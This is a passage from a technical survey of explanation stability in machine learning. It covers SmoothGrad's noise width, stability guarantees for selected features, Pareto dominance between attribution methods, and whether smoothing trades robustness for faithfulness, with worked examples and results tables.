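The correlation can be close to 1 even when the most important feature often changes. Suppose a model has ten features, and retraining never changes their order except that the top two swap places at random. Only one of the 45 pairs is unstable, so the expected correlation is 0.98, yet the main reason for a decision differs between two retrained models half the time. For users who see only the main reason, the swap rate of the top pair is more useful than the correlation. Features that carry nearly the same information are the hardest case, and the impossibility theorem of Caraker and colleagues concerns them.

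### Settings and random draws

An explanation can also change when the model and the input stay the same but the explanation method's settings differ. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen studied this problem in their 2020 paper *SAM*. Subhash and colleagues report that feature attributions for images in particular depend on these settings.

The unit $\max(0, x)$ shows how SmoothGrad's noise width affects its scores and its input robustness. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad's score is the probability that a noisy copy of the input is above 0. The table gives the values at $x = 0.01$.

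| Method | Score | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 100 |
| SmoothGrad, noise width 0.01 | 0.84 | at most 40 |
| SmoothGrad, noise width 0.1 | 0.54 | at most 4 |

More noise makes SmoothGrad's explanation more robust to input changes, but the score then depends on the noise width, a setting the user chooses and the plain gradient doesn't have. For models in general, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) proves a bound on SmoothGrad's Lipschitz constant that is proportional to the model's largest gradient and inversely proportional to the noise width. The same bound holds for a variant of LIME that draws its samples from continuous noise.

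Sampling noise is a separate issue, which more computing can make as small as the user likes. With a noise width of 0.1, the SmoothGrad score in this example typically misses its true value by about 0.07 with 50 samples and by about 0.007 with 5,000. Taking more samples does not, however, determine which noise width is right.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, tested how much of a feature ranking stays the same despite sampling noise. They ran each method 50 times on the same input to get a distribution of scores for each feature, then measured how much these distributions overlap. Their "k-stability" is the largest $k$ for which the top $k$ features are clearly separated from one another. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, two features count as clearly separated when their mean scores differ by at least about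 2.7 standard deviations.

One study compared LIME, SHAP, random scores and DiCE, a counterfactual method that can also produce importance scores, on 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. With random forests, SHAP's ranking was at least as k-stable as LIME's in every case on two of the datasets, and in 74% and 96% of cases on the others. On the first two datasets, SHAP used so many samples that its scores were practically identical in every run. DiCE was often close to random.

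A set of features can also be more stable than the order within it. On one dataset about customers who cancel a service, LIME's top six features were clearly separated from the rest in about 60% of cases, compared with about 30% for its top four.

Conti and colleagues warn that a completely unfaithful method can have perfect k-stability if it always returns the same distinct numbers. A faithful method can also have low k-stability when two features are almost equally important, because they are hard to separate.

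### Adding features to the selected set

Many explanations end up as a short list of features, such as the quarter of an image with the highest scores. Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, call such a list stable if adding more features to those on the list does not change the model's prediction. In one of their examples, a network classifies a picture as a goldfish, and still does so with 96% confidence when given only the quarter of the picture that SHAP selected. When one more patch is added, the network classifies the picture as an axolotl.

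This test applies to the prediction rather than the scores, so it is closer to sufficiency than to the other kinds of stability. A list of all the features also passes it trivially, because there are no features left to add.

Checking every possible addition is impractical because the number of additions doubles with each feature left off the list. Xue and colleagues therefore guarantee stability only up to a radius $r$, meaning that adding $r$ or fewer features does not change the prediction. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) call this hard stability in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*.

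To obtain the guarantee, Xue and colleagues replace the model with a smoothed one. Multiplicative smoothing makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a copy with probability $\lambda$ and sets it to zero otherwise, and averages the model's class probabilities over the copies. An added feature can only make a difference in the copies that keep it, which are a share $\lambda$ of the total. Each class probability therefore moves by at most $\lambda$ per added feature. In the worst case the leading class loses $\lambda$ while the runner-up gains $\lambda$, so the prediction is safe for up to

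$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{2\lambda}$$

added features, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed model's two highest class probabilities when it sees only the listed features. For example, a lead of 0.8 with $\lambda = ¼$ gives 1.6, which guarantees stability for one added feature. Since the lead cannot exceed 1, there is no guarantee at all for $\lambda$ above ½, and $\lambda = ¼$ covers at most two features.

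A larger radius requires a smaller $\lambda$, so the model receives less of each input and makes more mistakes. In the experiments of Xue and colleagues, accuracy fell more sharply for ResNet50, an older type of image network, than for two transformers, one for images and one for text. The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model, so it doesn't help someone who wants to explain the original. It also understates how much change the smoothed model can tolerate. When Xue and colleagues searched directly for harmful changes in 250 images, predictions often remained stable under changes covering as much as half the image.

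Jin and colleagues replaced the guarantee with a probability. Their soft stability is measured by the stability rate, the share of all additions of up to $r$ features that leave the prediction unchanged. They estimate it by trying random additions on the original model, with no smoothing. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true rate with probability at least $1 - \delta$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

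random additions. For an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, this is 738 runs of the model, however many features there are.

The test that takes less computation doesn't protect against the worst case. In the goldfish picture, 48 patches were left off the list. If the patch that produced "axolotl" were the only harmful one, the stability rate for adding up to one patch would be 48/49, or 98%, but the hard guarantee would fail. Jin and colleagues also use sampling to "certify" hard stability. If 59 random additions all leave the prediction unchanged, they can be 95% confident that no more than 5% of additions would change it. Some additions could still change the prediction, and an opponent could deliberately pick one of them.

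Soft stability distinguishes between explanation methods on image models, where lists from LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than lists from gradient-based methods, and all of them had higher rates than random lists. On a language model, the methods were hard to tell apart. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least ½, often raised the stability rate with little loss of accuracy, even though such smoothing is too weak to provide a useful hard guarantee.

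### When an explanation ought to change

More stability is not always better. The gradient of $\max(0, x)$ jumps at 0 because the model's behaviour changes there. The feature has no effect below 0 and its full effect above 0. SmoothGrad's score of 0.54 at $x = 0.01$ is a fair summary of the neighbourhood but a poor description of the model at that point. Sarpong and Commey see the real conflict as one between fidelity at a point and fidelity averaged over its surroundings.

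In one striking example of instability, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola altered a photograph of a dog so slightly that a person could hardly notice. The network's confidence that it showed a bull mastiff went from 0.7308 to 0.7307, yet the saliency map changed completely. A saliency map is computed directly from the gradient, so each map correctly describes how the network responds to slight changes in its image. The network's sensitivity to individual pixels had changed, although its answer had not. Subhash and colleagues cite a geometric reason for this. In neural networks, the surface formed by all inputs with the same output tends to be strongly curved, so the gradient, which is perpendicular to that surface, changes direction along it.

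If the model causes the instability, changing the model may help more than changing the explanation method. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (Khan, Hill and colleagues, 2022) shows that explanations tend to be more robust when the model's output varies smoothly around most inputs.

Some tests should look for a change in the explanation. Yeh and colleagues replaced the last layer of an image network with random numbers, so a faithful explanation had to change. The rank correlation between the explanations before and after was 0.17 for the gradient and 0.18 for Integrated Gradients, but it rose to 0.57 and 0.61 when they ignored the signs of the scores. High stability in this test is a bad sign because it suggests that the explanation depends more on the image than on what the network learned.

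Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think the right amount of stability depends on the purpose. An engineer looking for faults needs to know about every influence on the output, including erratic ones such as background noise. Someone who uses the model to learn about the world, such as the causes of a disease, cares about influences that persist across similar cases. That person may want an explanation that is more stable than the model itself. The 2021 paper *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* treats very high values of the Lipschitz constant as too sensitive and very low ones as not responsive enough.

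Subhash and colleagues raise a related objection to strict limits on the Lipschitz constant. Such limits restrict how much the explanation can change even when a small change in the input alters the prediction, which is when a user most needs a new explanation. They recommend making explanations as robust as possible while still meeting a faithfulness requirement, which raises the question of how much faithfulness is lost with each gain in robustness.

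## What it means for one explanation method to dominate another

To find out what robustness costs in faithfulness, one has to compare explanations on two criteria at once. Such a comparison needs a set $\mathcal{M}$ of alternatives, which may be single explanations or whole methods, and a list of criteria $L_1, \dots, L_m$. Each criterion is a number for which lower is better. An alternative $A$ dominates another alternative $B$ if

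$$L_i(A) \le L_i(B) \text{ for every } i \quad \text{and} \quad L_i(A) < L_i(B) \text{ for at least one } i$$

Someone who cares only about these criteria has no reason to choose $B$ when $A$ is available. In many pairs, however, neither method dominates the other, for example when $A$ is more faithful and $B$ is more stable.

An alternative is Pareto-optimal if nothing in $\mathcal{M}$ dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of score combinations that the Pareto-optimal alternatives reach. The ideal point combines the best score on each criterion taken separately:

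$$z^* = \Bigl( \min_{A \in \mathcal{M}} L_1(A), \; \dots, \; \min_{A \in \mathcal{M}} L_m(A) \Bigr)$$

Different alternatives may supply the different minima, so there may be no alternative that has all of these scores together.

A method is a universal winner, meaning it is at least as good as every rival on every criterion, exactly when it attains the ideal point. This is because the ideal point consists of the lowest score in the set on each criterion, and lower scores are better. A universal winner dominates every rival that does not tie with it on all criteria. If no method attains the ideal point, there is no universal winner, but one method can still dominate another, or even most of its rivals.

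Whether an explanation is Pareto-optimal depends on the set of alternatives. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) define Pareto optimality within a stated class, such as decision trees of limited size that imitate another model. A tree that is Pareto-optimal in this class may be dominated when larger trees are allowed. Because checking a whole class can take too much computation, they also define local Pareto optimality, which requires only that no tree in the class dominates the chosen one by a small margin. A much better tree may still dominate it.

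One of Tadesse and colleagues' formulas for Pareto optimality has the inequality the wrong way round. This appears to be a misprint, since the sentence before it gives the usual meaning.

### An example with two inputs

Take the model $f(x) = x^2$, which has a single feature, and explain its output at $x = 0$ and $x = 2$. Its gradient is $2x$, so the gradients at the two inputs are 0 and 4. An explanation of both predictions is a pair of scores $(a, b)$. Two of the losses that Tadesse and colleagues use, gradient matching for faithfulness and pairwise difference for input robustness, become

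$$F = a^2 + (b - 4)^2, \qquad R = (a - b)^2$$

Each loss can be zero on its own, so the ideal point is $F = 0$, $R = 0$. But $F$ is zero only for $(0, 4)$, where $R$ is 16, so no explanation attains the ideal point and none is best on both losses.

To find the front, fix the gap $d = b - a$, which also fixes $R = d^2$. The faithfulness loss is then $a^2 + (a + d - 4)^2$, which is lowest at $a = 2 - d/2$, where it equals $(4 - d)^2/2$. For gaps between 0 and 4 this gives $\sqrt{2F} = 4 - d$ and $\sqrt{R} = d$, so the front is

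$$\sqrt{2F} + \sqrt{R} = 4$$

As the gap shrinks from 4 to 0, $R$ falls and $F$ rises, so no point on this curve dominates another. Points with gaps outside this range are dominated. If the gap is negative, $F$ is above 8 and $(2, 2)$ is better on both criteria. If the gap is above 4, $(0, 4)$ is better on both.

| Explanation | $F$ | $R$ | $\sqrt{2F} + \sqrt{R}$ | What dominates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
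| (0, 4), the gradient | 0 | 16 | 4 | Nothing |
| (1, 3) | 2 | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 0 | 4 | Nothing |
| (2, 4) | 4 | 4 | 4.83 | (1, 3), among others |
| (0, 0) | 16 | 0 | 5.66 | (2, 2), among others |

The explanation $(1, 3)$ is exactly as robust as $(2, 4)$ and has half its faithfulness loss. Switching from $(2, 4)$ to $(1, 3)$ therefore improves faithfulness without reducing robustness, even though the two criteria conflict along the Pareto front.

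At either end of the front, a small loss on one criterion brings a large gain on the other. Starting from the gradient, a faithfulness loss of 0.02 lowers $R$ from 16 to 14.44. Starting from $(2, 2)$, raising $R$ to 0.04 lowers $F$ from 8 to 7.22. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes proper from non-proper Pareto-optimal solutions. Both ends are non-proper, because the gain on one criterion per unit lost on the other grows without limit close to them.

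The explanation $(2, 2)$ also shows that a Pareto-optimal explanation need not be good. It gives the feature the same score at both inputs, although slightly changing the feature has no effect at one and a strong effect at the other. No explanation dominates it, because any other constant explanation has a higher $F$ and any explanation that varies has a higher $R$.

Uninformative explanations can be Pareto-optimal in practice too. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices*, looked for heatmap methods that could explain a skin lesion classifier on a small device. They tested 67 combinations of method and settings, and compared the combinations that had complete data by their fidelity, stability and estimated computing resources needed. Fidelity, on a scale from 0 to 1, combined three measures of how the classifier's score responds when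 the regions the heatmap highlights are blurred or restored. Stability measured how similar an image's heatmap was to the heatmaps of slightly shifted, noisy copies of the image, with 1 meaning identical.

The most faithful option was plain class activation mapping (CAM), which draws its heatmap from the network's last convolutional layer. Its fidelity was 0.9397 and its stability about 0.82. Some other options reduced the heatmap to a single cell, so every image got practically the same uniform picture. These options had a perfect stability of 1.000 but a fidelity of 0.0502, and one of them was Pareto-optimal in each of the three use cases that Dehghani and colleagues considered. A minimum fidelity would exclude such heatmaps, and Dehghani and colleagues set a minimum of 0.70 for the more stable alternative that they recommend alongside CAM in two of the use cases.

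### When the ideal point is attainable

Tadesse and colleagues state that faithfulness, robustness, low complexity and smoothness (giving similar features similar scores) conflict unless the model has constant gradients, which means that it is linear. They do not prove this, but the proof is short for two of the properties if faithfulness is measured by gradient matching and robustness by pairwise difference. If the faithfulness loss is zero, the explanation equals the gradient at every input. If the robustness loss is zero, similar inputs have equal explanations. Both losses can therefore be zero only if similar inputs have equal gradients. If the inputs fill a connected region and nearby inputs count as similar, the gradient must be the same throughout the region, so the model is linear there. For a linear model, the plain gradient attains the ideal point on these two criteria and dominates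 every other explanation.

A model that is not linear may still have only a slight conflict. For two inputs with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$, the derivation above gives the front

$$\sqrt{2F} + \sqrt{R} = \lVert g_1 - g_2 \rVert$$

If the gradients were 0 and 0.04 instead of 0 and 4, the largest faithfulness loss on the front would be 0.0008 instead of 8.

The claim also needs qualifying when the comparison covers only a finite set of inputs, because the gradients then have to agree only at those inputs. The function $\sin x$ is not linear, but its gradient is 1 at every multiple of $2\pi$, so the gradient attains the ideal point on a test set of such inputs. A linear model is necessary but not sufficient for attaining the ideal on all four properties together. Tadesse and colleagues measure complexity by the sum of the absolute scores, which is lowest when every score is zero. A perfectly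 faithful explanation can reach that minimum only if the model's output never changes.

A different measure of faithfulness can remove the conflict. Tadesse and colleagues' version of function matching measures how closely the scores multiplied by the input reproduce the model's output. For $x^2$ at the inputs 0 and 2, any score reproduces the first output, since $a \times 0 = 0$, and the second requires $b \times 2 = 4$. The explanation $(2, 2)$ meets both conditions and is perfectly robust, so it attains the ideal point and is a universal winner. It dominates the gradient $(0, 4)$, which has a loss of 16 on both criteria. Under gradient matching, the same constant explanation is the least faithful point on the front.

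### Explanations, settings and models

A claim that one method dominates another can be about a single explanation, a method with fixed settings, all of a method's settings together, or an average over several models. The claim can be true for one of these but not for another.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025) scores individual explanations. For example, it measures stability by how similar a method's explanations are across repeated runs on the same input. Dehghani and colleagues instead average each option's scores over 2,004 test images. A method that dominates another on every input also dominates it on average, but a method that dominates on average may not dominate on every input. Suppose method $A$ has a loss of 2 on both criteria for every loan applicant, while method $B$ has a loss of 1 on both for nine in ten applicants and 21 on both for the rest. $A$ dominates $B$ on average,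 with a loss of 2 against 3 on each criterion, but $B$ gives most applicants a better explanation.

Choosing the better method separately for each applicant can reduce input robustness. In the two-input example, the constant explanations $(0, 0)$ and $(4, 4)$ are both perfectly robust. Taking the first score from $(0, 0)$ and the second from $(4, 4)$ gives $(0, 4)$, the least robust point on the front.

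Settings matter because the same method can behave very differently as they change. With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad with noise width $\sigma$ gives simple results for three one-feature models:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Effect of more noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^3$ | $3x^2$ | $3x^2 + 3\sigma^2$ | $F$ rises, $R$ stays the same |
| $e^x$ | $e^x$ | $e^{\sigma^2/2} \, e^x$ | $F$ and $R$ both rise |
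| $\sin x$ | $\cos x$ | $e^{-\sigma^2/2} \cos x$ | $F$ rises, $R$ falls |

The plain gradient dominates SmoothGrad at every noise width for the first two models, but neither method dominates the other for the third. Tadesse and colleagues saw the first two patterns in experiments with three-feature versions of the cubic and exponential models. More noise made SmoothGrad's explanations of the cubic less faithful without making them more robust, and could make its explanations of the exponential worse on both criteria. An average over models would therefore depend on how many of each kind it included.

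One way to compare two methods over all their settings is to check whether, for every setting of $B$, some setting of $A$ is at least as good on every criterion. Often neither method passes this test against the other because their curves cross. *Right Labels, Wrong Reasons* (2026) plots fidelity against the number of features in the explanation for three methods on five datasets. With five features or fewer, the methods were roughly level. From about 20 features onwards, the FLEX method matched or beat the others on some of the datasets. Its lead is hard to interpret because FLEX was scored on the same data it was fitted to, while the other methods were scored on their predictions for new data.

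Some researchers reduce a front to one number, the hypervolume, which is the volume between the front and the worst performance observed. If one front matches or beats another everywhere, its hypervolume is at least as large when both are measured from the same worst point. A larger hypervolume does not prove dominance, though, because the fronts may cross. *P2CE* (2026) uses hypervolume to compare methods for counterfactual explanations, with criteria such as how many features have to change. A rival method, MAPOCAM, had the largest hypervolume, but some of its explanations described outliers (cases unlike the rest of the data), which P2CE is designed to avoid. Plausibility was not one of the criteria in the hypervolume, so avoiding outliers did not improve P2CE's result.

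Combining several measures into one criterion can hide a similar disagreement. In the results of Dehghani and colleagues, CAM dominates a version that keeps only the strongest 46% of the heatmap, because CAM has higher combined fidelity, is more stable and needs less computation. But that version had the best score of any method on two of the three measures that make up fidelity, so CAM would not dominate it if those measures were separate criteria.

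Comparing methods on retraining stability requires several models. In the earlier example of income recorded in two identical columns, retraining changed the gradient from $(2, 1)$ to $(1, 2)$. The formula for the front still applies, with two models in place of two inputs, and gives $\sqrt{2F} + \sqrt{R} = \sqrt{2}$. Reporting $(1.5, 1.5)$ for both models is perfectly stable but has a total faithfulness loss of 1. Whether this explanation belongs in the comparison depends on whether a method may use both trained models or only one.

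### What weighted sums can find

A common way to choose a point on the front is to minimise a weighted sum of the criteria:

$$\min_{A \in \mathcal{M}} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i L_i(A)$$

Tadesse and colleagues compute explanations this way and let the user set the weights. If every weight is positive, the resulting explanation is always Pareto-optimal, because any explanation that dominated it would have a smaller weighted sum.

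In the two-input example, minimising $F + \lambda R$ means minimising $(4 - d)^2/2 + \lambda d^2$, which gives a gap of

$$d = \frac{4}{1 + 2\lambda}$$

A weight of $\lambda = ½$ gives a gap of 2 and therefore the explanation $(1, 3)$. As $\lambda$ grows from 0, the solution moves from the gradient along the whole front towards $(2, 2)$. Only the two ends of the front require a weight of zero on one criterion, and a solution found with a zero weight is not guaranteed to be Pareto optimal. For example, if $F$ has no weight, every constant explanation is equally good, including $(0, 0)$, which $(2, 2)$ dominates.

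Weighted sums can reach the whole front here because both losses are convex. A loss is convex if blending two explanations, in any proportion, never gives a higher loss than the same blend of their losses. For example, the average of $(0, 4)$ and $(2, 2)$ is $(1, 3)$, which has $F = 2$ and $R = 4$, while the averages of their losses are $F = 4$ and $R = 8$. On a plot of $R$ against $F$, the front therefore never bulges above a straight line between two of its points. All alternatives with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Minimising the sum moves this line towards the origin until it just touches the attainable scores, and with the right slope it can touch them at any point on the front. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states the general theorem that weighted sums can reach the whole front if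 all the losses are convex and the set of alternatives is convex too, meaning that every blend of two alternatives is also available.

A user who chooses from a short list of existing methods may not have such blends available. Suppose the only available explanations are $(0, 4)$, $(2, 2)$ and $(2, 5)$. The last has $F = 5$ and $R = 9$, and neither of the others dominates it. Its weighted sum is lower than that of $(0, 4)$ only if $5 + 9\lambda < 16\lambda$, which requires $\lambda > 5/7$, and lower than that of $(2, 2)$ only if $5 + 9\lambda < 8$, which requires $\lambda < 1/3$. No weight satisfies both conditions. *ParetoChat* (2026), which describes an interface for choosing between such trade-offs, calls the scores of an alternative like this an unsupported point.

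Setting a limit on one criterion and optimising the other avoids the problem. If $R$ may be at most 9, the most faithful explanation on the list is $(2, 5)$. With a suitable limit, this method can find any Pareto-optimal alternative, whatever the shape of the front. Subhash and colleagues take this approach when they advise maximising robustness subject to a faithfulness requirement.

### How units change the meaning of a weight

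Dominance depends only on which of two scores is lower, so multiplying a criterion by 100 or taking its square root does not affect it. Choosing an explanation by weighting the criteria is much more sensitive to their scale. For a fixed set of inputs, Tadesse and colleagues sum the faithfulness loss over inputs but the robustness loss over pairs of inputs. If the test set in the example contained each input twice, $F$ would double and $R$ would quadruple. The same weight $\lambda = ½$ would then give the explanation $(1⅓, 2⅔)$ instead of $(1, 3)$, although the model had not changed.

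Using plain distances instead of squared ones has an even larger effect. With $\sqrt{2F}$ and $\sqrt{R}$ as the criteria, the same explanations are Pareto-optimal, but the front is a straight line. Minimising $\sqrt{2F} + \lambda \sqrt{R}$ gives the gradient for every $\lambda$ below 1 and $(2, 2)$ for every $\lambda$ above 1. At $\lambda = 1$, every point on the front ties. The way the losses are written therefore affects whether weights give the fine control over trade-offs that Tadesse and colleagues see as an advantage.

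Many researchers rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 over the alternatives being compared. This removes the units but makes each alternative's score depend on which others are in the set. Dehghani and colleagues rescale this way within the Pareto-optimal set. For use in a clinic, they give fidelity a weight of 0.45, stability 0.40 and low cost 0.15. The table below applies only the fidelity and stability weights to three of their options. Binary-CAM turns the CAM heatmap into a map of on and off regions, here with a threshold of 0.9. Higher is better in every column.

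| Option | Fidelity | Stability | Weighted score, all three options | Weighted score without the uniform heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.9397 | 0.8205 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Binary-CAM | 0.5100 | 0.9271 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Uniform heatmap | 0.0502 | 1.0000 | 0.40 | – |

Binary-CAM gets the best weighted score only when the uniform heatmap is in the set; otherwise CAM does. This is because the uniform heatmap widens the fidelity scale so much that Binary-CAM's low fidelity looks moderate. For the clinical choice, Dehghani and colleagues required the most faithful option in the Pareto-optimal set, which was CAM, regardless of the weighted score.

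## Does robustness to input changes cost faithfulness?

Smoothing an explanation to make it more robust can either increase or decrease its faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues (2019) proved that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can make it both more robust and more faithful. Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, proved that SmoothGrad, which does this kind of averaging, can become less faithful as it becomes more robust. These results can both be right because the effect of smoothing depends on how erratic the explanation was to begin with and on how one measures faithfulness.

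### How smoothing can improve both

Smoothing replaces an explanation $\phi$ with its average over noisy copies of the input:

$$\bar\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\phi(x + \varepsilon)\bigr]$$

The noise $\varepsilon$ has the same distribution at every input. If $\phi$ is the gradient and the noise is Gaussian, the result is SmoothGrad with unlimited samples, but one can smooth any feature attribution this way.

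The first theorem of Yeh and colleagues concerns max-sensitivity, the largest change in the explanation within a given distance of the input:

$$S_{\max}(\bar\phi, x) \le \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[S_{\max}(\phi, x + \varepsilon)\bigr]$$

When the input moves by $u$, the smoothed explanation changes by the average of $\phi(x + \varepsilon + u) - \phi(x + \varepsilon)$ over $\varepsilon$. The length of this average is at most the average length of the differences, and each difference has length at most the max-sensitivity at $x + \varepsilon$. The max-sensitivity of the smoothed explanation is therefore at most the average max-sensitivity of the original explanation at the points $x + \varepsilon$. Smoothing helps most where the original explanation changes in different directions at different neighbours, because those changes cancel.

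The right-hand side describes the neighbours of $x$, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement at $x$ itself. In the earlier example of $e^x$, smoothing makes the explanation more sensitive at every input, yet the theorem still holds, with both sides equal.

The second theorem concerns infidelity. Write $\Delta(x, I) = f(x) - f(x - I)$ for the actual change in output under a perturbation $I$, and suppose someone uses a neighbour's explanation to predict the changes at $x$. The error is

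$$e = I \cdot \phi(x + \varepsilon) - \Delta(x, I)$$

Two constants compare this error with other quantities:

$$C_1 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(\Delta(x + \varepsilon, I) - \Delta(x, I))^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}, \qquad C_2 = \max_x \frac{\mathbb{E}_I\bigl[(\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\, e)^2\bigr]}{\mathbb{E}[e^2]}$$

$C_1$ is small if the model responds to a perturbation in nearly the same way at neighbouring inputs while the explanations there make large errors. $C_2$ is never above 1, and it is small if the neighbours' errors have opposite signs and cancel. The theorem is

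$$\text{INFD}(\bar\phi, x) \le \frac{C_2}{1 - 2\sqrt{C_1}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\bigl[\text{INFD}(\phi, x + \varepsilon)\bigr]$$

The proof first uses the fact that the smoothed explanation's error is the average of the neighbours' errors, so its mean square is at most $C_2 \, \mathbb{E}[e^2]$ by the definition of $C_2$. Here $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ is the mean squared error of the neighbours' explanations when they are evaluated at $x$. The proof then uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to show that $\mathbb{E}[e^2]$ is at most $1/(1 - 2\sqrt{C_1})$ times the neighbours' average infidelity, with each explanation evaluated at its own input. If $C_1 = 0.04$, this factor is $1/0.6$, and smoothing lowers infidelity below the neighbours' average if $C_2$ is less than 0.6.

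Yeh and colleagues state the theorem for $C_1$ up to $1/\sqrt{2}$ (about 0.71), but the proof needs $C_1 < ¼$, because the fraction is negative when $C_1$ is above ¼ and infidelity cannot be negative. Using the triangle inequality in the second step fixes this by giving the denominator $(1 - \sqrt{C_1})^2$, and that version holds for every $C_1$ below 1.

Another gap is that the bound uses the average infidelity of the neighbours. Yeh and colleagues note that this average is usually very close to the infidelity at $x$. But if the original explanation is unusually faithful at $x$, smoothing can make it less faithful there.

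### Stripes that smoothing averages out

An example in the appendix of Yeh and colleagues' paper shows why smoothing can help. They construct a continuous function of two features and divide the input plane into narrow diagonal stripes. The output depends on only one feature within each stripe, alternating between the first and the second. At the point $(20, 11.9)$ the output is 16 and the gradient is $(1, 0)$, which suggests that the second feature is irrelevant. At $(20, 12.1)$ the output is 16.1, but the gradient is $(0, 1)$. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives approximately $(½, ½)$ everywhere.

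Raising the second feature from 11.9 to 15.9 increases the output from 16 to 18. The gradient predicts no change, while the smoothed explanation correctly predicts a change of ½ × 4 = 2.

Both constants in the theorem are zero for this perturbation. As long as the second feature stays below the first, raising it by 4 always covers the width of two stripes of each kind and adds 2 to the output, so $C_1 = 0$. The gradient predicts an increase of 0 in half the stripes, which is 2 too low, and 4 in the other half, which is 2 too high. These errors cancel, so $C_2 = 0$. The gradient's infidelity is 4 everywhere, and the smoothed explanation's is 0.

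If the perturbation is small enough to stay inside one stripe, the gradient predicts the change exactly. The smoothed explanation predicts a change of half the step in either feature, which is wrong for both. For such perturbations $C_1 = 1$, and neither version of the theorem applies. For this model, smoothing therefore makes the explanation more faithful to large changes and less faithful to small ones.

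### What happened on images

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on images of handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and larger photographs (ImageNet). They averaged each explanation over 200 noisy copies and reported mean results for 50 images. The table shows their results for two of the three explanation methods. Each cell gives the value before and after smoothing, and lower is better.

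| Images and explanation | Max-sensitivity | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| Digits, Integrated Gradients | 0.77 → 0.22 | 2.75 → 1.52 |
| CIFAR-10, gradient × input | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, Integrated Gradients × input | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, gradient × input | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
| ImageNet, Integrated Gradients × input | 0.93 → 0.48 | 0.24 → 0.23 |

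The third method was guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that passes only positive signals back through the network. Smoothing never raised either loss for any of the three methods, including in a second set of tests on the digits. Two of the 24 figures did not change to two decimal places, so Yeh and colleagues' claim that both losses improved in every case is slightly too strong.

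Smoothing also improved faithfulness unevenly. It cut the gradient's infidelity by more than half on the digits but by only about 4% on ImageNet, even though it halved max-sensitivity there. These gains are not simply due to SmoothGrad producing smaller numbers, because Yeh and colleagues rescaled every explanation to its best size before computing infidelity.

### The trade-off for SmoothGrad

Tan and Tian prove that one can make the explanations of a non-robust model strictly more robust by combining the model with a kernel, which means explaining a version of the model averaged over nearby inputs. But the explanation method may then become less faithful. They prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad, argue that it can arise for any model, and report that experiments with six explanation methods and four network architectures support the theory.

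Gradient matching offers a simple way to see how such a trade-off comes about. The plain gradient has a loss of zero on this measure, so smoothing cannot improve it and makes it worse whenever the average gradient differs from the gradient at $x$. For a model with one feature and a small noise width $\sigma$, the difference is approximately

$$\bar\phi(x) - f'(x) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{2} f'''(x)$$

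The loss is the square of this difference, so it is tiny at first and grows with the fourth power of $\sigma$. For the model $\sin x$ at $x = 0$, greater robustness does reduce faithfulness, but the first small gain reduces it very little. Smoothing with $\sigma = 0.1$ lowers the pairwise difference between explanations by 1% and adds a faithfulness loss of 0.000025. With $\sigma = 1$, the pairwise difference falls by 63%, but the faithfulness loss rises to 0.15.

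Whether smoothing makes an explanation "strictly more robust" also depends on the measure and the model, as the earlier examples of $x^3$ and $e^x$ showed. For a linear model, smoothing does not change the gradient, so there is no trade-off between robustness and faithfulness.

*Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* used a quadratic approximation of the model near an input to identify a trade-off between the accuracy and the robustness of saliency maps. It did so two years before Tan and Tian, who present themselves as the first to introduce this trade-off. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) point out that networks built from units of the form $\max(0, x)$ have sharp transitions and sometimes rely on individual pixels. Methods that smooth this out in effect explain a surrogate, a simpler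 model that stands in for the original. They call the resulting distortion the "explanation gap".

### When smoothing stops being free

A small calculation, which comes from neither Yeh and colleagues nor Tan and Tian, helps reconcile the two results. In the earlier example, $f(x) = x^2$ has gradients 0 and 4 at the inputs 0 and 2. Suppose an erratic method gives the scores $(-2, 6)$, and each round of smoothing moves both scores halfway towards their average.

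| Explanation | Faithfulness loss $F$ | Robustness loss $R$ |
|---|---|---|
| (−2, 6), the noisy start | 8 | 64 |
| (0, 4), after one round | 0 | 16 |
| (1, 3), after two rounds | 2 | 4 |
| (1½, 2½), after three rounds | 4½ | 1 |
| (2, 2), the limit | 8 | 0 |

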